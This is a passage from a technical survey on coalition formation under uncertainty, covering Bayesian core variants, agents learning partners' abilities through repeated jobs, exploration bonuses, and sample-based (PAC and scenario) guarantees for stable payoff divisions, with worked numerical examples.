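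Members can also add random noise to their data before sharing it. *Data Sharing with Endogenous Choices over Differential Privacy Levels* (Bassily, Donahue and colleagues, 2026) studies organizations that pool data to estimate an average. More noise protects the organization that adds it but makes the estimate worse for everyone, so members who choose their own noise add too much. In an example with three identical members, the estimate has a variance of 1.48 when they choose for themselves, and their total cost, including the loss of privacy, is 6.72. When a designer chooses the noise to minimize that total, the variance is 0.89 and the total cost is 5.95.

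These three would do better apart, with a cost of 1 each. If they minded the loss of privacy only a tenth as much, sharing would be worthwhile, and each would have a cost of 0.74 if they chose their own noise levels and 0.69 if they all used the best common level.

The problem gets worse in large groups. If the harm from sharing doesn't depend on the number of members, a large enough grand coalition can't last when each member chooses its own noise. Bassily and colleagues found that it can last if a designer sets one noise level for all and lets each organization decide whether to join. The total cost then stays within a fixed multiple of the minimum. For example, if the most privacy-conscious member minds disclosure eight times as much as the least, the total is less than four times the minimum. However, their model assumes everyone knows how much each member values its privacy, and they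 leave the question of how to get members to report this honestly to future work.

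## Learning partners' abilities by working with them

Agents who expect to meet again can judge each other by doing a job together and seeing how it turns out, rather than relying on claims, offers or average costs. In *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning for Coalition Formation under Uncertainty* (2004), Chalkiadakis and Boutilier proposed a model in which agents form coalitions repeatedly and learn from the results. The model combines a test of which agreements are stable given the agents' current beliefs with a method for choosing partners when they also learn from each job.

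A coalition's earnings depend on its members' types. Each agent knows its own type and has private beliefs about everyone else's. The coalition chooses an action, such as which project to undertake, and the outcome is random. Everyone knows how likely each outcome is for given types, so the agents are uncertain only about the types. If B_i(t) is the probability that agent i assigns to the members of coalition C having types t, then i expects action α to earn

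Q_i(C, α) = Σ B_i(t) · Σ Pr(s | α, t) · R(s),

where the first sum runs over the possible types, the second over the outcomes s, and R(s) is what outcome s pays.

*Sequentially optimal repeated coalition formation under uncertainty* (Chalkiadakis and Boutilier, 2010) gives the example of a skilled carpenter who needs one of two electricians, here called A and B, to build a house. An ambitious project pays 1,000 if it succeeds, and a moderate one pays 500. The table shows what each project earns on average with each type of electrician, and what the carpenter believes.

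| Electrician's type | Ambitious project | Moderate project | Probability for A | Probability for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 800 | 450 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Medium | 400 | 400 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| Bad | 100 | 350 | 0.3 | 0.2 |

The carpenter expects 540 from an ambitious project with B and 415 from a moderate one. With A, the figures are 430 and 400. The carpenter therefore prefers an ambitious project with B if both electricians ask for the same share. If the carpenter could learn B's type before choosing the project, the expected amount would rise from 540 to 590.

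Members agree in advance on the action and on each member's fraction of the earnings. The agreement has to include the action because members with different beliefs may prefer different actions.

### Three versions of the Bayesian core

The *Bayesian core* is the set of agreements that no coalition blocks, given the agents' beliefs. It has three versions, which differ in what counts as blocking. E_i[x_j] is the payoff that agent i expects agent j to get on average under the existing agreement, and E_i[y_j] is the same expectation under a proposed one.

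- In the *weak* Bayesian core, coalition S blocks if E_i[y_i] > E_i[x_i] for every member i. Each member expects to gain, by its own beliefs.
- In the *strict* Bayesian core, on the usual meaning of "strict", S blocks if E_i[y_i] ≥ E_i[x_i] for every member and at least one of these inequalities is strict.
- In the *strong* Bayesian core, S blocks if some member i has E_i[y_i] > E_i[x_i] and also E_i[y_j] ≥ E_i[x_j] for every other member j. One member expects to gain and believes that nobody else in S would lose.

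The weak and strict versions rarely differ if agents can divide the earnings as finely as they like. A member who expects to gain can give up a tiny part of its share, so that the others expect to gain too.

The strong version can give a very different answer. Suppose A is good, B is medium, and each knows its own type. Everyone knows that the carpenter is good, and A has the same beliefs about B as the carpenter does. Each of the three can earn 100 alone, and only a carpenter working with one electrician can build a house.

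The carpenter agrees to an ambitious project with B for 70 per cent of the reward. The carpenter expects to receive 378, and B expects 120. A expects to earn 800 with the carpenter, so A must keep more than 12.5 per cent to do better than 100. The carpenter expects the two of them to earn only 430, and less than 87.5 per cent of that is less than about 376. The carpenter therefore refuses to join A, and the agreement with B is in the weak Bayesian core, even though a house built with A would actually earn twice as much.

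The agreement isn't in the strong Bayesian core, which uses only the proposer's beliefs to test agreements. If A offers the carpenter 60 per cent, A believes that the carpenter would get 480 instead of 378, even though the carpenter would expect only 258 and refuse. No agreement passes this test. If the carpenter worked with A, the carpenter could get at most 376 and would believe that B would accept 20 per cent of an ambitious project, even though B would expect only 80 from that offer and refuse.

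The strong version isn't always harder to satisfy, despite its name. Suppose two agents can earn 80 together and 30 each alone, but each thinks the other can earn 60 alone. Staying apart fails the weak test because both would gain from an equal split. But it passes the strong test because neither agent sees an offer worth making. Each believes the other would want at least 60 of the 80, which would leave it with less than the 30 it can earn alone.

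A fixed payment would help here, as it does in Ketchpel's auction. If A promised the carpenter 600 regardless of what the house earned, the carpenter would only need to trust A's ability to pay.

### What an agent infers from an offer

In all three versions, agents take their beliefs as given and don't consider why a partner is willing to sign. The iterated elimination that Ieong and Shoham use for interim blocking accounts for the partner's reasons.

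Suppose A asks for only 20 per cent of an ambitious project. By the carpenter's initial beliefs, the remaining 80 per cent is worth 344, less than the 378 expected with B. But a bad electrician would expect 20 from this offer and a medium one 80, and either could earn 100 alone. Only a good electrician would agree to it, so the carpenter can expect 640 and should accept. The carpenter can also infer from B's consent to 30 per cent that B isn't bad, but this raises the value of the existing agreement only to 455. The agreement with B is therefore stable in the weak Bayesian core but not under interim blocking.

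The weak test can also count a contract as a reason to leave when iterated elimination rejects it. In Ieong and Shoham's five-state example, both agents at first expected to gain from the alternative contract, but one of them would have lost by accepting it.

An agent using the weak test doesn't need to model what others believe, because it evaluates only its own payoff. Under the strong test, a proposer also considers whether its partners would accept, but judges this using its own beliefs. Under iterated elimination, agents reason from what their partners might know, so they need a common prior and must know what kind of information each agent has. The Bayesian core requires neither, so it also applies to agents with different priors.

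*Simple Coalitional Games with Beliefs* studies stability when agents have private beliefs and a coalition either wins or loses. It gives a fast algorithm for deciding whether any stable agreement exists when the agents form only the grand coalition. If they may divide into several coalitions, private beliefs make the problem harder than it would be with full information.

### How agents might reach a stable agreement

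The Bayesian core identifies stable agreements but doesn't explain how self-interested agents would reach one. Chalkiadakis, Markakis and Boutilier (2007), in *Coalition Formation under Uncertainty*, compared the core with the equilibria of a bargaining game in which agents make proposals that others accept or reject. They proved that if the Bayesian core is nonempty in the whole game and in every smaller game among some of the agents, then the bargaining game has an equilibrium that produces an agreement in the core. Conversely, any bargaining equilibrium with certain properties produces an agreement in the core, so the existence of such an equilibrium is a sufficient condition for the core to be nonempty. They also provide an algorithm that checks whether the core is nonempty in small games.

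Agents can also search for a stable agreement without calculating an equilibrium. As Chalkiadakis and Boutilier explain, Dieckmann and Schwalbe designed such a process for agents who know every coalition's value. In each round, every agent has a small chance of reconsidering its position. An agent that does so looks at the existing coalitions and the payoffs their members demand, and assumes that everyone else will stay put. It moves if it can do better elsewhere, and asks for the most that its new coalition could give it. Occasionally, it tries a move that looks unprofitable.

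These experiments matter because a group can get stuck. For example, the three founders could earn 90 together, but any two would earn less as a pair than apart. If one founder joins another at a loss, the third can then join them.

Dieckmann and Schwalbe proved that the process reaches the core with probability 1 if the core is nonempty. Chalkiadakis and Boutilier let agents propose actions as well and judge offers by their own beliefs. Their version eventually reaches the strong Bayesian core if that core is nonempty. This result doesn't apply to the carpenter and the two electricians, because they have no agreement that passes the strong test.

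### Updating beliefs after each job

After each job, the members of a coalition see the outcome and update their beliefs about one another by Bayes' rule:

new B_i(t) = z · Pr(s | α, t) · old B_i(t),

where z makes the new probabilities add up to 1. The table shows what the carpenter would believe about B after one job, and how much the carpenter would then expect from the better of the two projects.

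| Result | B is good | B is medium | B is bad | Expected from the next house |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before any job | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 540 |
| Ambitious project succeeds | 0.74 | 0.22 | 0.04 | 685 |
| Ambitious project fails | 0.22 | 0.39 | 0.39 | 391 |
| Moderate project succeeds | 0.54 | 0.29 | 0.17 | 566 |
| Moderate project fails | 0.29 | 0.35 | 0.35 | 412 |

If an ambitious project with B fails, the carpenter now expects more from A (430) than from B. The moderate project is less informative. It succeeds 83 per cent of the time, and a success hardly changes the carpenter's opinion of B, because even a bad electrician usually succeeds at it. The choice of project therefore also determines how much the carpenter learns.

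Agents outside the coalition don't see the result. If B and the carpenter fail at a job, A's opinion of B stays the same. After several jobs, agents who began with the same beliefs may have very different ones.

### Why an uncertain partner can be worth trying

Suppose the carpenter has a regular partner, with whom a house earns 500 on average, and has nothing more to learn about that partner. The carpenter's beliefs about A are the same as before, so an ambitious project with A would earn 430 on average. If A would accept the same share as the regular partner, we can compare the total earnings directly, and trying A once would earn 70 less on average.

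The project with A succeeds 43 per cent of the time. After a success, the carpenter would expect 602 from the next house with A, and would keep A as a partner. After a failure, the carpenter would go back to the regular partner. Each later house would therefore earn

0.43 × 602 + 0.57 × 500 = 544

on average, which is 44 more than without the trial. If the carpenter will build only one more house, the trial isn't worthwhile. With two more, the three houses earn 430 + 544 + 544 = 1,518 on average, compared with 1,500 if the carpenter never tries A. If one job were enough to reveal A's type for certain, later houses would average 590 and the trial would pay off after one.

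A carpenter who considers only the next house never hires A, so he never finds out that A is good and loses 300 on every house. Learning more about the regular partner can't correct this mistake.

To make this choice in general, an agent values an agreement by what it would earn now and what it could earn later with its new beliefs. In the equations of Chalkiadakis and Boutilier, an agent with share r_i values an agreement at

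Q_i(C, α, d, B) = Σ Pr(s | C, α, B) · [ r_i R(s) + γ V_i(B_s) ],

where d lists the payoffs the members demanded, which fix their shares, B_s is what the agent would believe after outcome s, and γ, a number between 0 and 1, gives future rewards less weight. An agent working alone could choose the option with the highest value. In a coalition, however, the partners have to agree. V_i is therefore an average over all the agreements that negotiation might produce, weighted by how likely each one is:

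V_i(B) = Σ Pr(C, α, d | B) · Q_i(C, α, d, B).

This is a *partially observable Markov decision process*, a planning problem in which the decision-maker can't see everything that matters and has to act on probabilities. Agents can solve it exactly only in very small cases, because the number of possible beliefs and agreements grows too quickly and an agent can't predict the next negotiation well without knowing what others have learned.

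### Approximate methods

Chalkiadakis and Boutilier tested five ways of approximating the value of an agreement:

- *Myopic* agents count only the expected reward from the next job. They value a house with A at 430.
- *Maximum a posteriori* (MAP) agents assume that each partner has its most likely type. They value a house with A at 400 and one with B at 800.
- *One-step lookahead* agents also estimate what they would earn from the job after next, by predicting a single step of the next negotiation. For the first 50 jobs, they assume that the others still have their original beliefs. After that, they assume that everyone believes what they do.
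- *Value of perfect information* (VPI) agents start from the myopic estimate and add a bonus for what they might learn.
- The fifth method calculates the same bonus from lookahead estimates.

The VPI bonus is the average gain from discovering a partner's type, counting the gain as zero when the discovery wouldn't change the agent's choice. Suppose the carpenter's regular partner is worth 500. Learning A's type would help only if A turned out to be good, in which case the carpenter would gain 300. A has a 0.3 probability of being good, so the bonus is 0.3 × 300 = 90. This raises A's value from 430 to 520, and the carpenter tries A. The agent's current favorite also gets a bonus if it might turn out to be worse than the second choice.

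The bonus contains two errors that partly offset each other. It overstates what the carpenter would learn by assuming that one job reveals a partner's type completely, but it counts the benefit for only one later job. If the regular partner were worth 530, A would be worth 430 + 0.3 × 270 = 511 with the bonus, so a VPI carpenter would never try A, although the trial would pay for itself after four more houses.

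The method also assumes that A will ask for the same share after proving to be good. Chalkiadakis and Boutilier expect capable agents to be in greater demand as others learn about them, and to get a larger share of the reward. If A could claim 200 of the 300 gained, the bonus would be only 30 and the trial wouldn't be worthwhile by this calculation.

### What the experiments found

Chalkiadakis and Boutilier (2008), in *Sequential Decision Making in Repeated Coalition Formation under Uncertainty*, simulated ten agents that form companies to bid for software projects. Each agent is an interface designer, a programmer or a systems engineer. The agents know each other's roles but not how good each agent is. A company needs all three roles and high total quality to have a good chance of a large profit. Agents earn no more per person in a pair than alone, so myopic agents have little reason to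 take the first step toward a larger team.

All ten agents used the same method. They formed coalitions 500 times in each run, with 50 rounds of negotiation each time, and γ was 0.985. Over 30 runs, VPI agents that started with uniform beliefs earned 67 per cent of what fully informed agents earned. When each agent started 70 per cent sure that any given partner's quality was something other than its true level, VPI agents earned 76.6 per cent. No other method earned more than 51.7 per cent.

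The misinformed agents did better, but they still gave the truth a 30 per cent chance. Agents with uniform beliefs gave it 25 per cent for programmers and 33 per cent for the other roles. By this measure, the two groups knew about as much as each other, so the experiment doesn't show that VPI works well for badly misled agents.

The 2010 paper adds a group of five agents: an expert designer, a good programmer, an expert engineer and two with poor skills. The table gives the average reward over the last 50 jobs, as a percentage of what fully informed agents earned.

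| Method | 5 agents, uniform | 5 agents, misinformed | 10 agents, uniform | 10 agents, misinformed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VPI | 50 | 46 | 77 | 74 |
| MAP | 92 | 41 | 70 | 55 |
| Myopic | 28 | 35 | 62 | 58 |
| VPI with lookahead | 29 | 26 | 42 | 46 |
| Lookahead | 29 | 27 | 40 | 43 |

VPI is the most dependable method but not always the best. MAP agents abruptly change their estimate of a partner when a different type becomes the most likely one, which leads them to try new partners. With five agents and uniform beliefs, this was enough for them to find good teams quickly and keep them. With misinformed beliefs, they earned less than half as much.

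Chalkiadakis and Boutilier attribute lookahead's poor results to its crude assumptions and short horizon. A lookahead run with ten agents could also take more than 25 hours, compared with at most about 700 seconds for VPI.

In another version, one agent made a single proposal before each job, and the group carried it out if the others accepted. Most groups earned two to four times as much over the whole run when they negotiated for 50 rounds instead. But with five agents, the single-proposal groups using VPI or either lookahead method earned more per job by the end, because they had tried more combinations of partners.

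#### Good teams without stability or accurate beliefs

The agents rarely settled on a stable agreement. Chalkiadakis and Boutilier counted a run as stable if the five agents were in the Bayesian core for at least the last 50 jobs. With full negotiation, MAP agents that started with uniform beliefs achieved this in 27 of 30 runs, but no other combination of method and beliefs ever did. VPI agents often passed through the Bayesian core without staying there. They still earned substantially more than agents that the researchers kept, without learning, in an arrangement that was stable given their initial beliefs. Agents seemed to reach stability more often in a longer test of 10,000 jobs. With ten agents the core is empty, so the researchers couldn't measure convergence.

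Most agents also remained wrong about each other. Ten agents have 90 beliefs about one another's quality. After 500 jobs with full negotiation and misinformed starting beliefs, VPI agents gave the true quality more than a 50 per cent chance in only 8 of the 90. In some cases they gave it as little as 4 per cent, down from 30 at the start. A likely reason is that a company's outcome depends on its members' total quality, so a poor result doesn't show who was responsible. An agent would have to work with several different teams to find out.

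Chalkiadakis and Boutilier point out that agents can do well without removing all their uncertainty. They need to learn only enough to choose good partners, and can ignore those who seem unpromising. But an agent with a bad reputation may then get no chance to correct it. In the two-agent example where each overestimated the other's outside option, neither made an offer, so they never worked together and couldn't discover their mistake.

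#### Using knowledge on new tasks

Beliefs about a partner's ability remain useful when the task changes. To test this, the researchers simulated five bandits who face two kinds of petty crime in turn for 400 rounds and a train robbery for the last 100. The petty crimes encourage the bandits to work in pairs, which makes it easier to judge a partner. If the "Good", the "Bad" and the "Ugly" then rob the train together, they have an 85 per cent chance of a large reward.

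When the bandits didn't know which task would come next, VPI agents collected 154,572 in reward over the last 100 rounds, myopic agents 66,051, lookahead agents 5,651 and agents using VPI with lookahead 3,088. MAP agents got about a tenth as much as lookahead agents. VPI also did best when the bandits knew the order of the tasks in advance. An organizer who needs a large team for an important job may therefore benefit from having the candidates work in changing pairs first.

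The 2010 paper also compares VPI with an adaptation of the protocol in which Kraus and colleagues' agents concede 20 per cent of their profit. With five agents, those using the adapted protocol earned almost nothing without learning. With myopic learning, they earned about as much as other myopic agents, while VPI agents earned close to half the maximum. Kraus and colleagues designed their protocol for single encounters, so this result mainly shows the benefit of learning.

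Chalkiadakis and Boutilier describe a later application in which W. T. Luke Teacy and others used a version of VPI to choose trustworthy sources of information. This version far outperformed the finalists of two international competitions, and its running time grew almost linearly with the number of agents, up to 60.

### Learning without strategy

The agents in these simulations learn only from the results of their jobs. They don't update their beliefs during negotiation, so the carpenter would miss what A's request for only 20 per cent implies. They also don't consider what others are learning about them. A skilled agent can't accept a small share at first to build a reputation and charge more later, and a group can't threaten to exclude a member who asks for too much.

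A full model would treat the whole series of negotiations and jobs as one game, in which each agent plans for how the others will interpret everything it does. Chalkiadakis and Boutilier consider this game impractical to solve except in the simplest cases. Their methods are approximations, with no guarantee of how close they come to an equilibrium. Because every agent in a group used the same method, the experiments don't show whether one agent would gain by switching to another. An agent might do better by letting others take the risk of trying new partners and then making an offer to a successful team.

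The type-based approach has nonetheless spread to practical problems. *Distributed Cooperation Under Uncertainty in Drone-Based Wireless Networks* (Mittal, Maghsudi and Hossain, 2020) applies it to drones that provide wireless coverage and can pool their power and radio channels. A drone's type is the probability distribution of its available power. Each drone estimates a partner's distribution from its observations and compares the estimate with the possible types, rather than using Bayes' rule. Drones share information only within their own coalition. They converge to a coalition structure that no single drone has an incentive to leave. The aim is to maximize the network's total transmission rate, so the drones have less reason to mislead each other than competing contractors would.

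### A bonus for unfamiliar coalitions

*Un concept de solutions avec un biais d'exploration* (Guéneron and Bonnet, 2023) includes the value of learning in its definition of stability. Its agents learn about whole coalitions instead of individual types. Each coalition's reward is random, and the agents estimate its average from past results, which everyone can see. They also assign each coalition an *interest*, which can be high if they know little about it.

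Write μ(C) for the estimated average reward of coalition C, i(C) for its interest and x(C) for what its members receive in total under the current agreement. If agents simply add interest to reward, an agreement belongs to the *λ-core* when every coalition C satisfies

x(C) + i*(C) ≥ μ(C) + i(C) − λ.

Here i*(C) is the interest that the members of C already have in their current coalitions, with each coalition's interest divided equally among its members. The agents choose an agreement that satisfies the condition with the smallest possible λ.

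Suppose agent 1 can work with agent 2 or agent 3, and nobody earns anything otherwise. Agents 1 and 2 have worked together many times and expect 60, with an interest of 2. Agents 1 and 3 have hardly worked together and expect 50, with an interest of 20. Without interest, agents 1 and 2 would form a stable coalition. With interest included, that coalition needs a λ of at least 9, because even if agent 1 takes all 60, agents 1 and 3 have a combined total of only 61, compared with 70 if they worked together. If agents 1 and 3 do work together, a λ of 2 is enough. The agents therefore give up 10 in expected reward to learn more about the less familiar pair.

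Because members share the interest equally, the rule favors small coalitions. Guéneron and Bonnet justify this by arguing that several small coalitions produce more separate observations than one large one. Their method can also learn that two agents work unusually well together, whatever their individual skills. But with ten agents there are 1,023 coalitions to learn about, and agents learn nothing directly about one coalition from experience with another. Agents who learn about types can apply what they know about a partner to every team that includes it.

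In their experiments, the λ-core was very effective when coalitions' rewards followed no pattern. It did better than an *ε-greedy* strategy, which usually chooses what looks best and occasionally at random, except when the rewards were highly structured. *Are exploration-based strategies of interest for repeated stochastic coalitional games?* reports a result less favorable to exploration. Its agents used a neural network to estimate rewards. Those that explored made better estimates, but agents that always formed the coalitions that looked best earned the most.

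## Estimating stable agreements from samples

Agents who don't know the probabilities may still have a record of what some coalitions earned in the past. They can look for a division of the reward that fits this record, but it may fail when a coalition or an outcome occurs that isn't in the record. Researchers have worked out how much data makes such a failure unlikely. The amount depends on what the data contain and who might leave.

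### Fitting a division to the record

*Learning Cooperative Games* (Balcan, Procaccia and Zick, 2015) gives the example of a department head who wants to divide bonuses so that no group of employees is paid less than it could earn alone. With 20 employees, she would need to know the value of more than a million groups, meaning what each could earn alone. Suppose she has only m records, each showing one group and its value. Balcan and colleagues assume that the values are fixed and that each record is an independent random draw from the possible groups. Some groups may be more likely to be drawn than others, and she doesn't need to know the probabilities.

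She then looks for the payments x_i with the smallest total that satisfy

Σ x_i ≥ v(S) for every recorded group S,

where the sum runs over the members of S. A computer can solve this problem quickly. The total can't exceed what it would take to satisfy every group, because the recorded groups are only some of them. If the game has a core, the payments therefore cost at most v(N), and she can give any leftover money to anyone without upsetting a recorded group.

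The result is *probably approximately correct* stability. With probability at least 1 − δ, the samples yield a division that a newly drawn coalition would block with probability at most ε.

Suppose the technology company's record shows that each founder earns 20 alone and that the scientist earns 50 with either partner, but omits the 50 that the backer and the president would earn as a pair. The lowest payments that satisfy every recorded coalition are 30 for the scientist and 20 for each of the others, which leaves 20 of the company's 90. If the founders share the leftover equally, the backer and the president get 53.3 together and stay. If the scientist takes all of it, they get only 40 together and leave, even though the payments satisfy every coalition in the record.

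### Why the number of agents matters

A short argument shows how many records are enough:

1. Call a division bad if a newly drawn coalition would block it with probability greater than ε. If an analyst picked a bad division before seeing the record, the chance that none of the m recorded coalitions would block it is below (1 − ε)^m. With ε = 5 per cent, 90 records bring this chance below 1 per cent.
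2. The analyst actually picks the division to fit the record, so the test has to rule out every bad division that the record might suggest.
3. The problem has one unknown payment per agent. With n agents and a fixed rule for breaking ties, at most n of the records determine the solution. Removing the other m − n records would not change it.
4. The solution can therefore be bad only if some n records lead to a bad division and none of the other m − n coalitions blocks it. There are C(m, n) ways to choose n records from m, so the probability of a bad solution is at most C(m, n) · (1 − ε)^(m − n).

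The number of possible coalitions doesn't appear in this bound. With ε at 5 per cent and δ at 1 per cent, about 2,300 records are enough for 20 agents and about 4,500 for 40, although the number of possible coalitions rises from about a million to about a trillion. The analyst can also set aside 90 records and use them only to test the finished division. If none of those coalitions blocks it, the first step gives the same 5 per cent limit with 99 per cent confidence.

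Jha and Zick (2019), in *A Learning Framework for Distribution-Based Game-Theoretic Solution Concepts*, give a general bound of the same kind. The number of records they require is proportional to

(1/ε) · (d · log(1/ε) + log(1/δ)),

where d is the largest number of coalitions for which some choice of payments can produce every combination of blocking and not blocking. When agents divide money, d is at most n.

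The analyst doesn't have to predict what the unrecorded coalitions would earn, which can be much harder than finding a stable division. For example, Balcan and colleagues study games in which a coalition's value is how much traffic its members' links can carry through a network. Under a standard assumption in complexity theory, no efficient algorithm can learn these values from random samples, but the method above finds a division that is probably stable.

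Money makes this possible, because a high enough payment satisfies any coalition. In *hedonic games*, agents care only about which group they join and can't compensate each other. *PAC learning and stabilizing Hedonic Games* (2023) cites a theorem by Jha and Zick that an efficient method exists for a class of these games exactly when an algorithm can always find a grouping that no recorded coalition blocks. Sometimes no algorithm can guarantee this, because the grouping may have to include coalitions that nobody has observed.

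### When the values themselves are random

Now suppose that the founders earn 90 together for certain, but that each pair's earnings vary between 30 and 70. The *robust core* contains the divisions that pay every coalition at least the most it could earn. It is empty here, because the three pairs' shares would have to total at least 210, but they total only 180, since each founder belongs to two pairs. If each pair earns 50 on average, the game of expected values still has many stable divisions.

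In *Probabilistically robust stabilizing allocations in uncertain coalitional games*, Pantazis, Fabiani and colleagues (2022) point out that the robust core also requires agents to know the highest possible values and doesn't let them accept even a small risk. They use the *scenario approach*, which replaces each coalition's highest possible value with its highest value in K past outcomes. Each outcome shows what every coalition would have earned. The *scenario core* is the set of divisions that no coalition would have blocked in any of these outcomes.

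Their guarantee limits the probability ε that a new outcome would make any division in the scenario core unstable. With confidence 1 − β, ε is at most the solution of

C(K, d) · (1 − ε)^(K − d) = β,

where d is now the number of coalitions smaller than the grand coalition. The three founders can form six such coalitions. If β is one in a million, 500 outcomes limit the risk to 8.6 per cent and 2,000 outcomes limit it to 2.6 per cent. Ten agents can form 1,022 smaller coalitions, and for them 2,000 outcomes give a nearly useless limit of 76 per cent.

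The number of coalitions matters because the guarantee covers every division in the scenario core, and each coalition's demand may come from a different outcome. If the agents instead use a fixed rule to select one division, at most n outcomes determine it, and the limit for ten agents falls to about 3.8 per cent.

Sakr, Araldo and colleagues (2025), in *Co-Investment under Revenue Uncertainty Based on Stochastic Coalitional Game Theory*, also argue that the robust core is too strict. They study a network operator and several service providers who share the cost of computing equipment near mobile users. Eliminating every risk would prevent any meaningful investment, so they calculate a lower bound on the probability that nobody gains by leaving. In their simulations, this bound reaches 1 when the providers are of similar size, but it can be close to zero when revenues vary a lot. They then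 test only whether every participant makes a profit, which is still very likely. A likely profit makes the investment worth considering, but a participant may still earn more by leaving.

### What agents lose by not sharing samples

In *Probably approximately correct stability of allocations in uncertain coalitional games*, Pantazis, Fele and colleagues (2023) let each agent keep its own sample of outcomes, so agents may disagree about which divisions are stable. They count a division as stable only if it gives every coalition at least the highest value that any of its members has seen that coalition earn.

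Each agent i calculates a limit ε_i on the risk that a coalition containing it will block the division in a new outcome. For a single division, the limit is

ε_i = 1 − [ β_i / ((n + 1) · C(K_i, s_i)) ]^(1 / (K_i − s_i)),

where K_i is the number of outcomes agent i has seen, s_i is how many of them help determine the division, and β_i is the chance that the limit is wrong. The guarantee says that, with confidence of at least 1 − Σ β_i, the total risk is no more than Σ ε_i.

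Suppose the three founders have seen 3,000 outcomes altogether and want the guarantee to fail at most one time in a million. The table shows the limits the formula gives.

| What the founders know | Limit on the risk |
|---|---|
| All three share 3,000 outcomes | 1.2% |
| All three have seen the same 1,000 outcomes | 3.4% |
| Each has privately seen a different 1,000 outcomes | 6.9% |

The private samples contain three times as much information as the shared 1,000 outcomes but give a guarantee only half as strong. This is because the proof adds up the three founders' risks as if they never overlapped, and bounds each founder's risk using only that founder's data. The division may be safer than the guarantee suggests, since both members' data protect each pair.

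If no division satisfies every observed demand, Pantazis and colleagues choose the one with the smallest total shortfall. The guarantee then weakens as more outcomes have a shortfall. In all these versions, they assume everyone knows what the grand coalition will earn, which the founders of a new company usually don't. They also take each agent's data as given, although a founder could get a larger share by reporting higher earnings for their pairs than they observed.

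Agents are less likely to find that no division is stable if they require stability only on average. In *Distributionally robust stability of payoff allocations in stochastic coalitional games* (Pantazis, Franci and colleagues, 2023), each coalition considers all the probability distributions close to its own sample and asks for the highest average value that any of them gives. As the samples grow, the resulting core approaches the core of the game of expected values. Larger groups need more reliable estimates for each coalition, because the guarantee requires every coalition's estimate to be good enough. If the estimates are independent and each is 99 per cent reliable, overall confidence is 94 per cent for three agents but close to zero for ten.

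### Choosing which coalitions to test

An organizer may be able to run trials instead of relying on old records. *Learning the Expected Core of Strictly Convex Stochastic Cooperative Games* (Tran, Ta and colleagues, 2024) studies an organizer who picks one coalition at a time and sees one random reward from it. The organizer knows what the grand coalition earns on average and wants a division that is stable on average.

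Sometimes no finite number of trials is enough to find a stable division reliably. If the three pairs of founders earn 70, 60 and 50 on average, the only stable division of the 90 is (40, 30, 20). If the organizer's estimate of that division is even slightly wrong, some pair gains by leaving. Tran and colleagues proved that when the core has fewer than n − 1 dimensions, as it does here, an organizer can't guarantee more than an 80 per cent chance of finding a stable division. This matters less if agents won't leave for a tiny gain.

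To avoid thin cores, they assume that an agent always adds at least ς more to a larger coalition than to a smaller one within it. The founders' original game meets this condition because each founder adds 20 alone, 30 to one partner and 40 to two. If the founders join in a fixed order and each receives the amount they add, the payoffs form a corner of the core, such as (20, 30, 40).

An estimated corner may lie just outside the core, so the algorithm estimates n corners and averages them. For the founders, it can use (20, 30, 40), (40, 20, 30) and (30, 40, 20), whose average is (30, 30, 30). This division gives each pair 60, and a pair could earn only 50 on its own, so the division stays in the core despite small estimation errors. The algorithm keeps sampling until the average is sure to be in the core for any true corners within the margins of error.

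With rewards scaled to lie between 0 and 1, the number of trials is at most proportional to n¹⁵/ς⁴, apart from logarithmic factors, where n is the number of agents. A different choice of corners reduces n¹⁵ to n⁵, but only if the corners are far enough apart, which is hard to check in advance. In simulations with 2 to 10 agents, the number of trials grew nearly as fast as the second bound. Nobody has proved a lower bound for this problem, so a much faster method may exist.

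### Learning from a fixed data set

Trials can be expensive or disruptive. Cohen (2026), in *Offline Learning of Nash Stable Coalition Structures with Possibly Overlapping Coalitions*, gives the example of a consulting firm that has to assign consultants to teams using only its records of past projects. Consultants can belong to several teams and don't pay each other. The firm looks for a *Nash stable* grouping, in which no consultant would gain by switching teams alone. The core instead requires that no group could leave and make all its members better off. A grouping can meet either condition without meeting the other, because a consultant who switches teams alone doesn't need the new teammates to benefit.

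Cohen compares two kinds of feedback. With *semi-bandit* feedback, the records show how much each consultant benefited from working with each teammate. With *bandit* feedback, they show only each consultant's total benefit.

With the more detailed feedback, the records must include every team size that could result when one consultant leaves a stable grouping. Cohen gives an example where a single size is missing. Six agents each join one of two teams, and the first team appears in the records only with two, four or five members. In one game, the first team has two or six members in a stable grouping, while in another it has five. The two games produce identical records, so in at least one of them any algorithm must choose a grouping where some agent can gain at least ½ by moving, on a scale where a teammate is worth between −1 and 1. More records of the same kind don't help.

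The records must cover the right pairs as well as these sizes, although Cohen also concludes that covering the sizes is sufficient. If two consultants have never worked together, records of other teams can't show how well they would get on, however many of those teams are the right size. Records of randomly assigned teams avoid this problem.

Totals are harder to learn from. Suppose consultant A has always worked with both B and C and gained a total of 0.6. B may be worth 0.9 and C −0.3, or the reverse, so the firm can't tell which of them A would rather avoid. Cohen proves that with bandit feedback, an error of at least 1/20 can remain however many records there are, even if they cover all the necessary team sizes. The records must instead be about as informative as a large sample of the groupings that would result if any one agent left a stable grouping.

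When the data are good enough, the error shrinks in proportion to 1/√M, where M is the number of records, so halving the error takes four times as many records. But the proven bounds are very loose. With five agents, five possible teams and semi-bandit feedback, Cohen's formula requires at least 13 billion records to guarantee an error below 1 with 99 per cent confidence.

The algorithm did much better in simulations with 5 to 25 agents and 100 to 30,000 records. When past teams were random, it found groupings that were close to stable. It failed to do so when only one agent's past choices varied.

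### Why departures aren't random

The main objection to probably approximately correct stability is that agents look for the coalition that would benefit them most, rather than leaving in a random one. That coalition may rarely appear in the records. With 20 agents and all coalitions equally likely, a 5 per cent limit still allows about 52,000 coalitions to block the division, and any one of them is enough to break the agreement.

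Past behavior can also be a poor guide once the payments change. The backer and the president may never have worked as a pair because their old shares were generous. If the new division gives the scientist all the leftover money, the backer and the president have a reason to work without the scientist.

Balcan and colleagues reply that records of past coalitions can show which ones are likely to form. If agents have only ever worked in pairs, perhaps because larger groups are hard to organize, a division of the reward that fits the records will probably be stable against departures by pairs. This argument is reasonable when distance or poor communication limits who can work together and the new payments don't give agents much more reason to overcome those limits.

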